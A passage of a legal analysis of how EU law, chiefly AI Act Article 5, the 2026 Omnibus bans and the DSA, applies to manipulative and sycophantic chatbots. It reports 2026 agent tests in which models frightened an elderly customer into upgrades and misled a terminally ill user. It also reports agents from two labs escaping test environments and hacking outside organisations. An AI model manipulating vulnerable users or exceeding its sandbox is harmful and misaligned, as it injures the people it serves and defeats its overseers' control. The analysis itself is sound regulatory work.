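The ban covers changed beliefs less clearly than changed decisions. In paragraph 78 of its guidelines, the Commission says manipulation can impair how people form opinions and beliefs. But the article requires a changed decision and harm that follows from the changed behaviour. The two texts are consistent if distorting a belief counts as a way of distorting the decisions based on it. An authority would then have to identify such a decision, for example a vote, a donation or a signature on a petition.

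An authority could not simply infer from a change of opinion that someone had voted differently. In the last of the 2026 experiments, a model persuaded people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group gave, while professional canvassers added about 7 pence. Persuasion by chatbot can therefore change what people do, at least when little is at stake. But the paper also cites earlier work in which the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated. Because ballots are secret, an authority would have to rely on what voters said about their vote.

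The ban's requirement of harm is the largest obstacle to applying it here. A voter who supports the power station because of false claims has not suffered any of the main kinds of harm described above, such as injury or financial loss. In paragraph 86, the Commission adds that these may combine with "broader societal harms". This seems to mean that societal harm can make another harm worse but is not enough by itself.

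Some arguments support a broader reading. The Act's stated aims include protecting democracy, recital 28 mentions democracy in explaining the bans, and in paragraph 93 the Commission wants authorities to consider systemic and indirect effects. OECD's *AI Chatbot Biases Influence Public Political Opinions* (2026), an entry in an incident database that does not represent the organisation's official views, classes the slant in the GPT-4o history summaries as indirect harm to communities. However, the ban protects individuals and a "group of persons", and "communities" in general are not obviously such a group. Paragraph 91 requires material and significant effects on individuals. The Act also lists AI systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which would be odd if influencing an election were in itself a harm that triggered the ban.

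In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the researcher Mor Naaman estimates that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. If one conversation in a hundred changed a vote, swaying that many would take two million conversations leaning the same way, which campaigns would find difficult. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports estimates that persuading a voter by chatbot costs $48–75, compared with $100 by traditional methods, but that traditional methods currently reach more people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, stress that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. A popular general-purpose chatbot already has an audience, and a slant learned in training would push many of its users in the same direction,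 with no rival campaign to cancel it out.

Article 5 is most likely to apply to political persuasion when it leads to particular people being injured. If a chatbot's false claims about a minority persuaded users to attack its members, the harm would be physical and the victims identifiable, and the Commission gives incitement to violence against minorities as an example. A false claim that tipped a close referendum but injured no one would probably fall outside the ban, even if it changed more people's decisions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to covering that danger, because its category of harmful manipulation includes influence over large populations.

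## A 2026 test of workplace agents, and who answers for a breach

A campaign that asks a chatbot to argue for a candidate wants to change people's minds, but a company that uses an AI agent for customer service may want only more sales and leave the agent to work out how to get them. If the agent frightens an elderly customer into buying something, that company set the goal, the model chose the means, and another company may have trained the model. In 2026 the Aithos Research Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, tested how twelve models behave in situations like this.

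### The simulated workplaces

Aithos describes its tool, LARA (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents), in *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance*. LARA gives a language model, the agent, a simulated job with tools such as email, customer records and a calendar. A second model, the auditor, plays the customer or colleague and makes up what the agent's tools return. Three more models read the conversation alongside the text of one legal provision and judge whether the agent broke it. Human reviewers, some of them lawyers, checked the verdicts and overruled some.

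The first release had ten scenarios, each built around one provision. Four tested provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and six tested provisions of the AI Act, including points (a) and (b) of Article 5. Aithos ran the scenarios more than 3,000 times. The business magazine Raconteur lists some of the scores.

| Model | Runs in which it complied |
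|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7% |

In the scenarios based on Article 5, the models broke the law in 80% of runs. Later models may do better. The vendor MolTrust (2026) reproduces a leaderboard from 8 June on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63%.

There were two Article 5 tasks that no model passed. In one, based on point (b), an elderly woman contacts customer service, worried by routine notices about a firmware update and a low battery. The company has instructed the agent to try to sell upgrades to every customer. All the models expressed concern for her and then pressed her to buy. GLM-5.1 told her that "if you had a fall and couldn't reach your phone, nobody would know". Claude Opus 4.7 suggested that her daughter might pay the extra €13.

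In the other task, an engineering manager asks for an overview of how engaged employees are, based on their work messages. Aithos treats this as inferring emotions in the workplace, which Article 5(1)(f) bans except for medical or safety reasons. Every model complied. In one published run, Claude Opus 4.7 raised ethical concerns but still did the task, citing the manager's authority.

### How far the tasks forced the violation

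Aithos designed the scenarios so that an agent could not reach its goal without breaking the law. This is true of the engagement overview if producing it is illegal. The agent could only comply or refuse, so the result shows that the models did not refuse, but not how they would choose between legal and illegal means.

The sales task left the agents more room, because an instruction to try to sell upgrades to everyone does not require frightening anyone. An agent could have told the woman that the notices were routine, mentioned the upgrade once and accepted her answer. The models themselves brought up a fall and the daughter's money. This is good evidence that a model given an ordinary commercial goal may come up with an exploitative method that nobody asked for.

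The test is poor evidence of how often this happens. Aithos built the auditor to pressure models and get past their initial resistance, and let it read their internal reasoning. Aithos did not instruct the agents to obey the law. It says its rates are useful for comparing models but do not predict what agents do in real deployments. The judges agreed with the human reviewers 96.7% of the time, but the reviewers were correcting existing verdicts, which may have made agreement more likely.

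*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) consists of 60 harmless requests, expanded to 600 by rewording, that an agent can carry out either lawfully or unlawfully. The researchers check only the actions in the agent's first response against a fixed list. No auditor pushes the agent, so a violation is better evidence of the model's own tendencies than it would be under an auditor's pressure. The benchmark covers consumer protection, discrimination and four other fields, but it has no category for manipulation.

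Neither test shows where a model's behaviour came from. A model may press a customer because its training text was full of sales talk, because developers rewarded it for following instructions, or both. Two more versions of LARA's sales task would help to establish who is responsible. In one, the agent would get no sales instruction, and if it still frightened the woman, the deployer's goal could not be the cause. In the other, the company would add a sentence forbidding pressure on anxious customers. If that stopped the behaviour, the deployer could easily have prevented it. Aithos plans to test agents with explicit instructions to follow the rules.

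Models can resist unlawful instructions. In one of the GDPR scenarios, a financial company told its agent never to reveal which partners received customers' data. Claude Opus 4.7 questioned this instruction every time and complied in only 8% of runs. A provider would therefore find it hard to argue that safeguards inside the model are impossible.

### Would the two tasks break the bans?

A failed run in LARA is not the same as a breach of Article 5. The Bundesnetzagentur stresses that the article requires an assessment of each case, and both tasks leave out facts that an authority would need.

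In the sales task, the missing element is significant harm. The woman would lose €13, perhaps every month, and the European Commission requires effects on the individual to be material and significant. The sum may matter to someone on a small pension, but most authorities would probably want more, such as a series of unnecessary purchases. Her age would also have to be the reason she was easier to influence.

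The harm is clearer in one of LARA's tests of point (a), where GPT-5.4 convinced a terminally ill user that a 30-year fixed annuity was the best place for their savings. The annuity would have left the user's heirs with nothing. The ban covers harm to other people, so the heirs' loss would count as well as the user's.

A different weakness of the emotion task is that it may fall outside the ban on inferring emotions at work. In its guidelines, the European Commission limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, and excludes the analysis of sentiment in written text. On that reading, an agent that infers emotions from employees' emails would not break the ban, though it might well break data protection law. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, so a court could disagree.

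### Provider, deployer and model developer

Suppose a telecoms company uses an agent like the one in the sales task, and customers suffer significant harm. The European Commission applies the manipulation ban to both providers and deployers, each within its own responsibilities (paragraph 62), and takes into account who in the chain is best placed to prevent the practice (paragraph 20).

Its paragraphs 39 to 41 divide the duties between deployers and providers. A deployer must not use any AI system in a prohibited way, which includes getting round the provider's safeguards. A provider must not release a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, as already mentioned, or one that customers are reasonably likely to use in such a way. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the provider should also build in safeguards and exclude prohibited uses in its terms. The safeguards need only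 be feasible and proportionate.

The word "behave" matters most for manipulation learned in training, because it makes the provider of a general-purpose chatbot responsible for what the chatbot is likely to do on its own, even if every customer has good intentions.

| What the deployer asks for | What the agent does | Deployer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play on older customers' fears | Plays on their fears | In breach | In breach if it could foresee this use and had no adequate safeguards |
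| Sell upgrades to every customer | Plays on their fears | Exposed, above all once transcripts or complaints reveal it | Exposed, because an ordinary instruction triggers the behaviour |
| Answer customers' questions | Pushes upgrades and plays on fears | Can argue that it could not foresee this | Mainly responsible |

The sales task is the middle case. Under point (b), which omits the word "purposefully", an authority could proceed against both companies. Under point (a), a court that required a human purpose would find that the telecoms company wanted sales. The models in LARA chose the frightening remarks, so both companies could say that nobody meant to manipulate anyone. On the Commission's broader reading, this argument would fail if the behaviour was systematic, but a deployer that had monitored its agent and corrected it promptly would still have a good defence.

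In the emotion task, a single manager made the request. According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission considers the deployer to be whoever decides to deploy a system and how people use it. That is normally the employer, so the employer would answer for a request that its management never discussed.

According to Aithos, the organisation that provides or deploys an agent is liable, and the company that offers the language model is not. That is true of a company that supplies only a model, since Article 5 covers systems. But many model developers also sell finished agents and chatbots, which makes them providers of systems. The telecoms company may also be both provider and deployer. According to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, a business that builds its own system on Microsoft's OpenAI models and puts it into service under its own name may become a provider. Microsoft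 has an interest in this reading, but the Act's definition of a provider supports it.

Some lawyers interpret the ban more broadly. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* notes that Article 5 names neither providers nor deployers, and argues that it covers any entity that places a prohibited system on the market. On that reading, a reseller could also be in breach.

The company that trained the model is usually best placed to prevent learned manipulation, but the company that deals with the customer bears most of the risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents widen the knowledge gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. The telecoms company can read what its agent wrote to the woman, but it does not know what the model was rewarded for in training. The model's developer knows that but may never see the conversation.

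### What a notice to customers can do

OpenAI's notice to customers, described in the first section, has some value because it excludes the uses that Article 5 bans, as the Commission expects of providers. But it misstates the law on the point that matters here, because it describes manipulation as techniques "intended to materially distort" behaviour, whereas the Act covers techniques with the objective or the effect of doing so.

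A customer who relied on that summary would conclude that unintended manipulation is lawful. The telecoms company only wanted to sell upgrades, so it might see no reason to check its agent's conversations. The next item in the notice describes exploitation of the vulnerable without mentioning intent, so the same customer would get a more accurate idea of point (b).

A notice also cannot deal with manipulation that the customer neither requested nor knows about. Terms of use restrict what customers do, and a customer can obey them fully while the model flatters or frightens someone. Only testing and safeguards in the model or system can address that, so an authority would have to judge OpenAI's safeguards, not its notice.

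### Who enforces the bans

National market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check whether products comply with EU law, are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 5 (Pingen, 2025), and have been able to do so since 2 August 2025. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so a company with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000. The authority must also consider how responsible the company was, given the precautions it took, so it can fine a provider and a deployer differently for the same conversation.

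The AI Office supervises some systems directly. The 2024 Act gave it powers over systems whose provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but did not clearly exclude national authorities. The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, gave the Commission exclusive competence over these systems, including those where two companies in the same group developed the model and the system. It also added systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Because ChatGPT is designated under the Digital Services Act, this gives the Commission a second basis for supervising it.

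The Commission can now also use inspections, binding commitments, fines, and periodic payments that pressure a company until it complies (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems used in law enforcement, border control and the courts, and systems used by certain financial institutions.

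Draft procedural rules of 12 October 2026 would give the Commission five years to fine a company. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Such a long period suits cases of learned manipulation, where harm may take months to appear and longer to trace.

The division can split a single case between two authorities. If the telecoms company built its agent on a licensed model, a national authority supervises it. If it bought a finished agent from the model's developer, the AI Office supervises the developer, while the national authority still supervises the telecoms company as an independent deployer. The two authorities would examine the same conversations and could disagree about who was at fault.

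Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The woman's daughter or Aithos could do so. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or to compensation. The AI Office has its own Complaint Tool for reports about providers, according to a Commission press release in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

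### The record up to December 2026

No authority appears to have announced a decision or a fine under point (a) or (b) as of early December 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a case unrelated to manipulation as the Act's first enforcement test. A national authority may still be examining a complaint that has not been made public.

That case concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked them for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has said that the requests cover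 security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales, the limit for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, rather than the 7% limit for breaches of Article 5.

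The inquiries may still affect cases about manipulation. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. A company accused of releasing a manipulative chatbot might similarly claim that its training records come from the exempt phase. But the exemption limits which conduct the Act regulates, and an authority investigating a released product would use the records only as evidence about that product.

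Slow enforcement has ordinary causes too. CMS reports that member states were still setting up their authorities in July 2026, and according to the Commission's press release, enforcement will depend on whether they have enough resources. Article 5(1)(a) is also a hard provision to start with. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the article's threshold as high and some of its conditions as highly subjective.

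### Proving that a model learned to manipulate

The Commission's reading does not require intent, but an authority still has to find out where the behaviour came from, because that affects which company is responsible and whether the behaviour was incidental. In the telecoms case, the evidence would be spread over at least two companies.

| Question | Evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
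| Did the agent manipulate customers? | Complete conversations | Deployer |
| Did somebody ask it to? | The agent's instructions, including earlier versions | Deployer or system provider |
| Did training produce the behaviour? | Versions of the model before and after training, and records of what earned reward | Model developer |
| Did customers decide differently? | Sales and cancellations under different versions of the agent | Deployer |
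| Did a company know? | Test results, complaints and staff messages | Each company |

An authority can start without any company's help by running paired tests like those described earlier. In an invented example, testers send the same worried message 200 times as an 80-year-old and 200 times as a 40-year-old, and the agent mentions a fall or another danger in 60 conversations from the first set and 20 from the second. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The result would show that the agent adapts its pressure to age, which is hard to call incidental, but it would not show why.

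To answer that, the authority would remove the company's instructions and then compare versions of the model, as with the clinging companions. Records of what the training rewarded would strengthen the case, and so would evidence that the behaviour grew as training continued. Retraining a copy of the model without the suspect reward would give even better evidence, but the cost might be disproportionate in most cases.

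National authorities can use general EU product law to demand documents and technical data from the companies they supervise, but they have less power over a model developer that is not itself under investigation. Article 75(3) of the 2024 Act lets them ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about a model, but only when they are investigating a high-risk system, which a sales agent normally isn't.

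The Commission's access to models is much wider. Under the implementing rules in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it can demand a model's source code and weights, and access to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators are doing, so that the provider cannot tailor its conduct to the evaluation. These rules are for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models, so in an Article 5 case about a chatbot the AI Office would have to rely on its new inspection powers.

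The authority would bear the burden of proof. In competition cases, the Court requires the Commission to prove an infringement and gives the company the benefit of any doubt, and it would probably do the same for fines this large. Internal documents could therefore decide a case. A message from an engineer warning before the release that the agent frightens older customers would show that the company could foresee the harm. If the Court also required a human purpose, such a message is probably the closest an authority would get to proving one.

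## The 2026 ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent

In July 2026 the EU's legislators added two bans to Article 5, one concerning sexual images of people who did not consent and the other concerning child sexual abuse material. The manipulation ban requires an authority to prove distorted behaviour, actual or likely significant harm and perhaps a human purpose, but the two new bans do not.

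Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had offered tools for making intimate images of real people. The scandal that followed led to the new ban, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

The manipulation ban was of little use against such tools, because when a stranger uses one to undress a woman in a photograph, she makes no decision that the system could distort. In the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2026), members noted "significant legal uncertainty" about whether any of the existing bans covered these tools.

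### What the legislators added

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus, adds points (ba) and (bb) to Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, unless national law permits it, for example for a criminal investigation or to test whether a system complies with the ban.

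Both points name the same three acts as the manipulation ban, which are placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A new paragraph 1a then limits when those acts are unlawful:

- A provider breaks the ban if making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- A provider also breaks the ban if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The outcome must follow from the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities", without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent it, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and correct any misuse that people observe or report.
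- A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material.

The rule on missing safeguards expressly mentions training. An image model learns what bodies look like from its training pictures, so it may be able to make a nude image of a stranger even if nobody at the company intended it. The provider is responsible for this ability if it is both foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate.

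In recital 12 the legislators give examples of safeguards:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- designing prompts safely and controlling outputs
- checking users' prompts while the system runs
- classifying and filtering content
- restricting how people may use the system
- detecting abuse
- letting people report material so that the provider can act on it

Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The steps a provider must take to correct misuse depend partly on how it released the system, since a company that has published a model openly cannot recall every copy. A service that makes intimate images of consenting adults can remain lawful, but it needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

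Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, exactly 22 months after the manipulation ban took effect.

### How the ban differs from the manipulation ban

| | Sexual images, point (ba) | Manipulation, point (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not needed if the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards are inadequate | Disputed, because of the word "purposefully" |
| Effect on a decision | Not needed | Material distortion |
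| Harm | No proof needed | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely |
| Provider's safeguards | Their absence is an element of the ban | Not in the article, but a possible defence under the Guidelines |
| Deployer | Liable only if it uses the system to make such material | Liable for using a system that meets the conditions |

Either side could use the 2026 ban to interpret "purposefully" in the older ban on manipulative AI. A company could argue that legislators expressly covered unintended outcomes in paragraph 1a but left "purposefully" in point (a) when they amended the same article. An authority could answer that "purposefully" describes a technique, and that legislators specify whose purpose they mean when they want a human one. It could cite the new ban, which covers deployers only if they use the system "for the purpose of" making the images. Neither argument is strong, because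 paragraph 1a applies only to the two new bans and an earlier Parliament negotiated point (a).

The legislators decided in advance that sexual images made without consent are harmful. In recital 11 they describe such material as sexual violence and abuse, with potentially serious and lasting psychological effects, so an authority does not have to show that a particular victim suffered. They could not simply do the same for manipulation, because much of it does no serious harm, as when a chatbot flatters someone into buying a second coffee.

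The authority has to prove that a provider's safeguards were inadequate, because this is an element of the new ban. A provider with adequate safeguards does not break the ban if an image occasionally gets through. Under point (a), a company in the same position has to rely on the Commission's incidental exception and its remarks on precautions, which a court could reject. But the new ban demands more of providers than the "appropriate" measures in the Guidelines, because their safeguards must work reliably and they must also correct misuse.

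The term "reproducible" serves much of the same purpose as "incidental" does in the Guidelines, and it is easier to apply because a tester can repeat a request and count how often the forbidden output appears.

The new ban is more lenient towards deployers. It does not cover a deployer that generates such material by accident, or one that uses a poorly protected system for lawful work. If the same rule applied to manipulation, a telecoms company that bought its AI sales agent from another firm would not be in breach when the agent frightened elderly customers, as long as the company wanted only sales. This would place responsibility on the provider, but it would also excuse a deployer that had read the complaints and done nothing.

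### A manipulation ban on the same model

A ban drafted in this way might read:

> No provider may place on the market, or release an update to, an AI system if its design, training or functions make it reasonably foreseeable and reproducible that the system will deceive users, or exploit their emotions or doubts, in ways that influence decisions about their health, safety or finances. The ban applies only if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct observed or reported cases.

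The draft omits "purposefully" and does not require proof of significant harm. Instead, it covers only subjects where a bad decision can have serious consequences. It mentions updates because a chatbot may learn to manipulate people after its launch.

Suppose an authority tests the well-being chatbot from the first section. It sends 100 messages from invented users who report dizziness but are eager to keep training, and the chatbot plays down the symptom in 70 replies. The outcome is reproducible, and it was foreseeable given the Commission's warning about RLHF and OpenAI's account of its failed update. If the company checked only users' ratings before each release, it would be in breach. The authority would not have to establish whether the man with the training plan would have kept to it anyway, or whether anyone had a heart attack.

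A competitor might run the same test before every update, exclude ratings of conversations about symptoms from its training data, and quickly correct the cases users report. It would probably not be in breach even if its chatbot once praised a dizzy user.

The main objection is that a forbidden image is easier to identify than a manipulative answer. A reviewer can usually see whether a picture shows a recognisable person's intimate parts, and then only has to find out whether that person consented. Even so, the legislators needed a very long recital to cover borderline cases. It lists the body parts concerned, excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, and allows a system to brighten an existing intimate picture but not to expose more of the body.

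By contrast, "you've come too far to stop now" may be good encouragement for a healthy runner but dangerous for a dizzy one. A reviewer has to know what the user wrote earlier, whether the chatbot's medical claims were true and what a balanced reply would have been to classify that sentence.

Some of the safeguards in recital 12 would also work less well against manipulation. A filter can block an image before anyone sees it, but filtering manipulation out of training conversations may only change the form it takes, as happened with the booking assistant in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. User reports would also help less, because people often like flattering replies and see nothing to report, while a woman who finds a fake picture of herself knows that she never posed for it.

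Vague wording could also make companies too cautious. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International and others, argues that the image ban's concepts of intimacy and sexual content may be too broad, and that companies may filter out lawful material such as information on sexual health. Similarly, a provider unsure which replies count as manipulative might make its chatbot refuse to discuss symptoms or comfort anyone.

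EDRi also warns against holding providers liable merely because outsiders can jailbreak a general-purpose system (trick it into ignoring its safeguards). That concern matters less for learned manipulation. Unlike someone who makes a sexual image of a stranger, the man who asked about his training plan was using the chatbot as the company intended.

Point (a) already requires authorities to identify manipulation, so the difficulty of doing so is not a decisive objection. Repeated tests can also reveal a tendency to manipulate without a certain verdict on each reply. But the difficulty is a good reason to keep the requirement of significant harm, which excludes cases where the manipulation is debatable and the consequences are slight. The legislators could keep that requirement and replace only "purposefully" with the test of foreseeability, reproducibility and safeguards. The well-being company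 would still be in breach if it kept releasing a chatbot that encouraged dizzy people to train harder, since serious injury would be reasonably likely.

### Proposals made during the Omnibus negotiations

The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no new bans, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Spain proposed one, and Belgium supported the aim but did not want a ban to delay the rest of the package. The Council and the Parliament each included a ban in their negotiating positions in March 2026. Parliament's negotiators followed the Council's example, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*, although individual members had already proposed their own versions in February.

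Those versions, which appear in the European Parliament's *Amendementen 171* (2026), differ widely. The Left group's amendment resembled the manipulation ban. It required an intention to make sexualised material of identifiable people without their consent, and serious harm that had occurred or was likely. The Greens would have banned any system that could make sexualised or intimate material of people and facilitate sharing it without consent. The culture committee adopted a similar text, and neither version included a test of safeguards. Cuatrecasas notes that the final text defines the circumstances in more detail than either institution's position. The legislators had a proposal based on intention and harm, but chose to cover foreseeable outcomes as well.

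Adnan Dibrani, Evin Incir and Christel Schaldemose proposed an amendment that would have split the manipulation ban, point (a), into two parts. The first repeated the existing text, including "purposefully", so the amendment would not have changed how the ban applied to a chatbot that had learned to flatter its users. The second banned deepfakes of real people made without their consent, with an exception for clearly creative or satirical works. The proposers justified the deepfake ban as protection against a form of identity theft.

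An amendment by Brando Benifei and twelve other members would have affected chatbots more. Besides systems that make sexual images, it would have banned AI systems that provide operational guidance, planning, instructions or assistance for serious crimes against life or physical integrity, such as murder and terrorism. An authority would not have had to prove purpose, distortion or harm. The ban would have covered a chatbot that helped a user plan a killing, even if the user had already decided to kill. It is less clear whether it would have covered a chatbot that only praised the plan, as in the British case of the man who wanted to kill the Queen. The adopted regulation does not ban AI systems that help with serious crimes.

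Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether its list of bans needs amending. EDRi argues that the legislators should have used this procedure instead of hurrying new bans through a package meant to simplify the law. The culture committee complained that the Commission had missed the deadline for an earlier assessment. The annual review would be the natural occasion to reconsider the word "purposefully", once authorities have some experience of applying it.

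Amendments 171 to 181 all concern Article 5, but none mentions companion chatbots, and the adopted regulation adds no ban on them. Parliament had addressed companions separately, in its work on protecting children online. In October 2025 its consumer protection committee recommended a minimum age of 16 for using social media and AI companions without parental consent, according to The Star's *EU lawmakers propose social media ban for under-16s* (2025). The full Parliament adopted a non-legislative resolution on the subject on 26 November, by 483 votes to 92, according to Tamim's *Protection of Minors Online* (2025). After the Grok scandal, lawmakers also pressed the Commission to use existing digital laws against the risks that companion chatbots pose to minors, as MLex's *EU lawmakers raise pressure to crack down on AI-fueled online harm* reports.

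## Other EU rules that cover chatbot manipulation

The well-being company might escape the manipulation ban because a court ruled that the ban requires a human purpose, or because no authority could show that serious harm was likely. It would still have to comply with other EU laws that apply regardless of intent. Some of these laws bind only the largest companies, and others cover only decisions about buying or using a product.

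### Duties on the most capable models

Article 5 of the AI Act covers AI systems, but Article 55 places duties on providers of the general-purpose models inside them if those models have "systemic risk". This risk comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the many products that rely on a model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. Drafters of the detailed rules expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have these duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The well-being company would have them only if it had trained such a model itself.

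These providers must evaluate their models and protect them from theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A provider can breach Article 55 by failing to look for a risk, so the AI Office does not have to prove that anyone wanted to manipulate users or that a user was harmed.

The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by signing it or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories must pay particular attention to four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, they must write scenarios of how it could arise in the real world, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*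 (2025) explains.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition includes models that greatly improve these methods, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

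One-to-one sycophancy does not fit this definition well. The man with the training plan is neither a large population nor a high-stakes decision-maker, and "strategic" suggests a plan, which raises the same doubts as "purposefully" does in Article 5. Flattery pushes each user towards whatever that user already favours, so although GPT-4o flattered a very large population, its flattery had no common direction that one could call a strategy. A chatbot that learned to favour one side before a referendum would fit much better.

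The Code separately lists model propensities, or tendencies, that can be a source of systemic risk. These include misalignment with human intent, hallucination, and using capabilities in harmful ways, such as to manipulate or deceive. The list does not name sycophancy. Because the list covers how the model itself tends to behave, a provider cannot ignore manipulation merely because the model learned it in training. But a propensity matters under the Code only if it contributes to a systemic risk, and a mild tendency to flatter would not.

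Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four. ALLAI's analysis mentions risks to public health, fundamental rights and societal well-being. If a model encouraged eating disorders in every product that used it, its provider would find it hard to deny that this was a risk to public health. The Code also requires signatories to report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days. The AI Office could therefore learn of a suicide that followed months of conversation with a chatbot without anyone having to show manipulation first.

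One signatory, Google, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which determines when a model's abilities call for extra protection. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse its manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the expected result. Because the threshold concerns what a model can do when somebody misuses it, a chatbot that habitually flatters people could stay far below it.

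In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, nine days before it began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. It said it would address persuasion through its usage policies and Model Spec instead. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, it now has to assess harmful manipulation anyway. Methods for doing so still seem unsettled, since CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce spent part of its third meeting on how to identify manipulation scenarios.

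### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services that the Commission has designated as very large, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot on the list. By January 2027 OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the service's systemic risks, including negative effects on minors, elections and users' physical and mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

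These duties suit learned manipulation well. Article 34 covers risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of a service, including its algorithms, whether or not a person designed the behaviour. It also covers mental well-being, which the Code's definition of harmful manipulation does not mention. OpenAI has to consider foreseeable effects before there is proof that they have occurred, and Article 35 then requires it to take reasonable and effective measures against them. A single bad conversation is not a breach, but a provider that never tested for sycophancy could be in breach even if no user was hurt. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

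It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. The decision does not appear to separate search from chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its messaging service. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which Article 34 also covers.

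If the dizzy man asks ChatGPT about his symptom and it searches the web and gives him an overly optimistic summary of the results, the answer comes from the designated function. If it answers from what the model learned in training, OpenAI could argue that the reply falls outside its assessment. That distinction would make little sense for sycophancy, because the same model writes both answers and its tendency to agree does not depend on where it found the facts.

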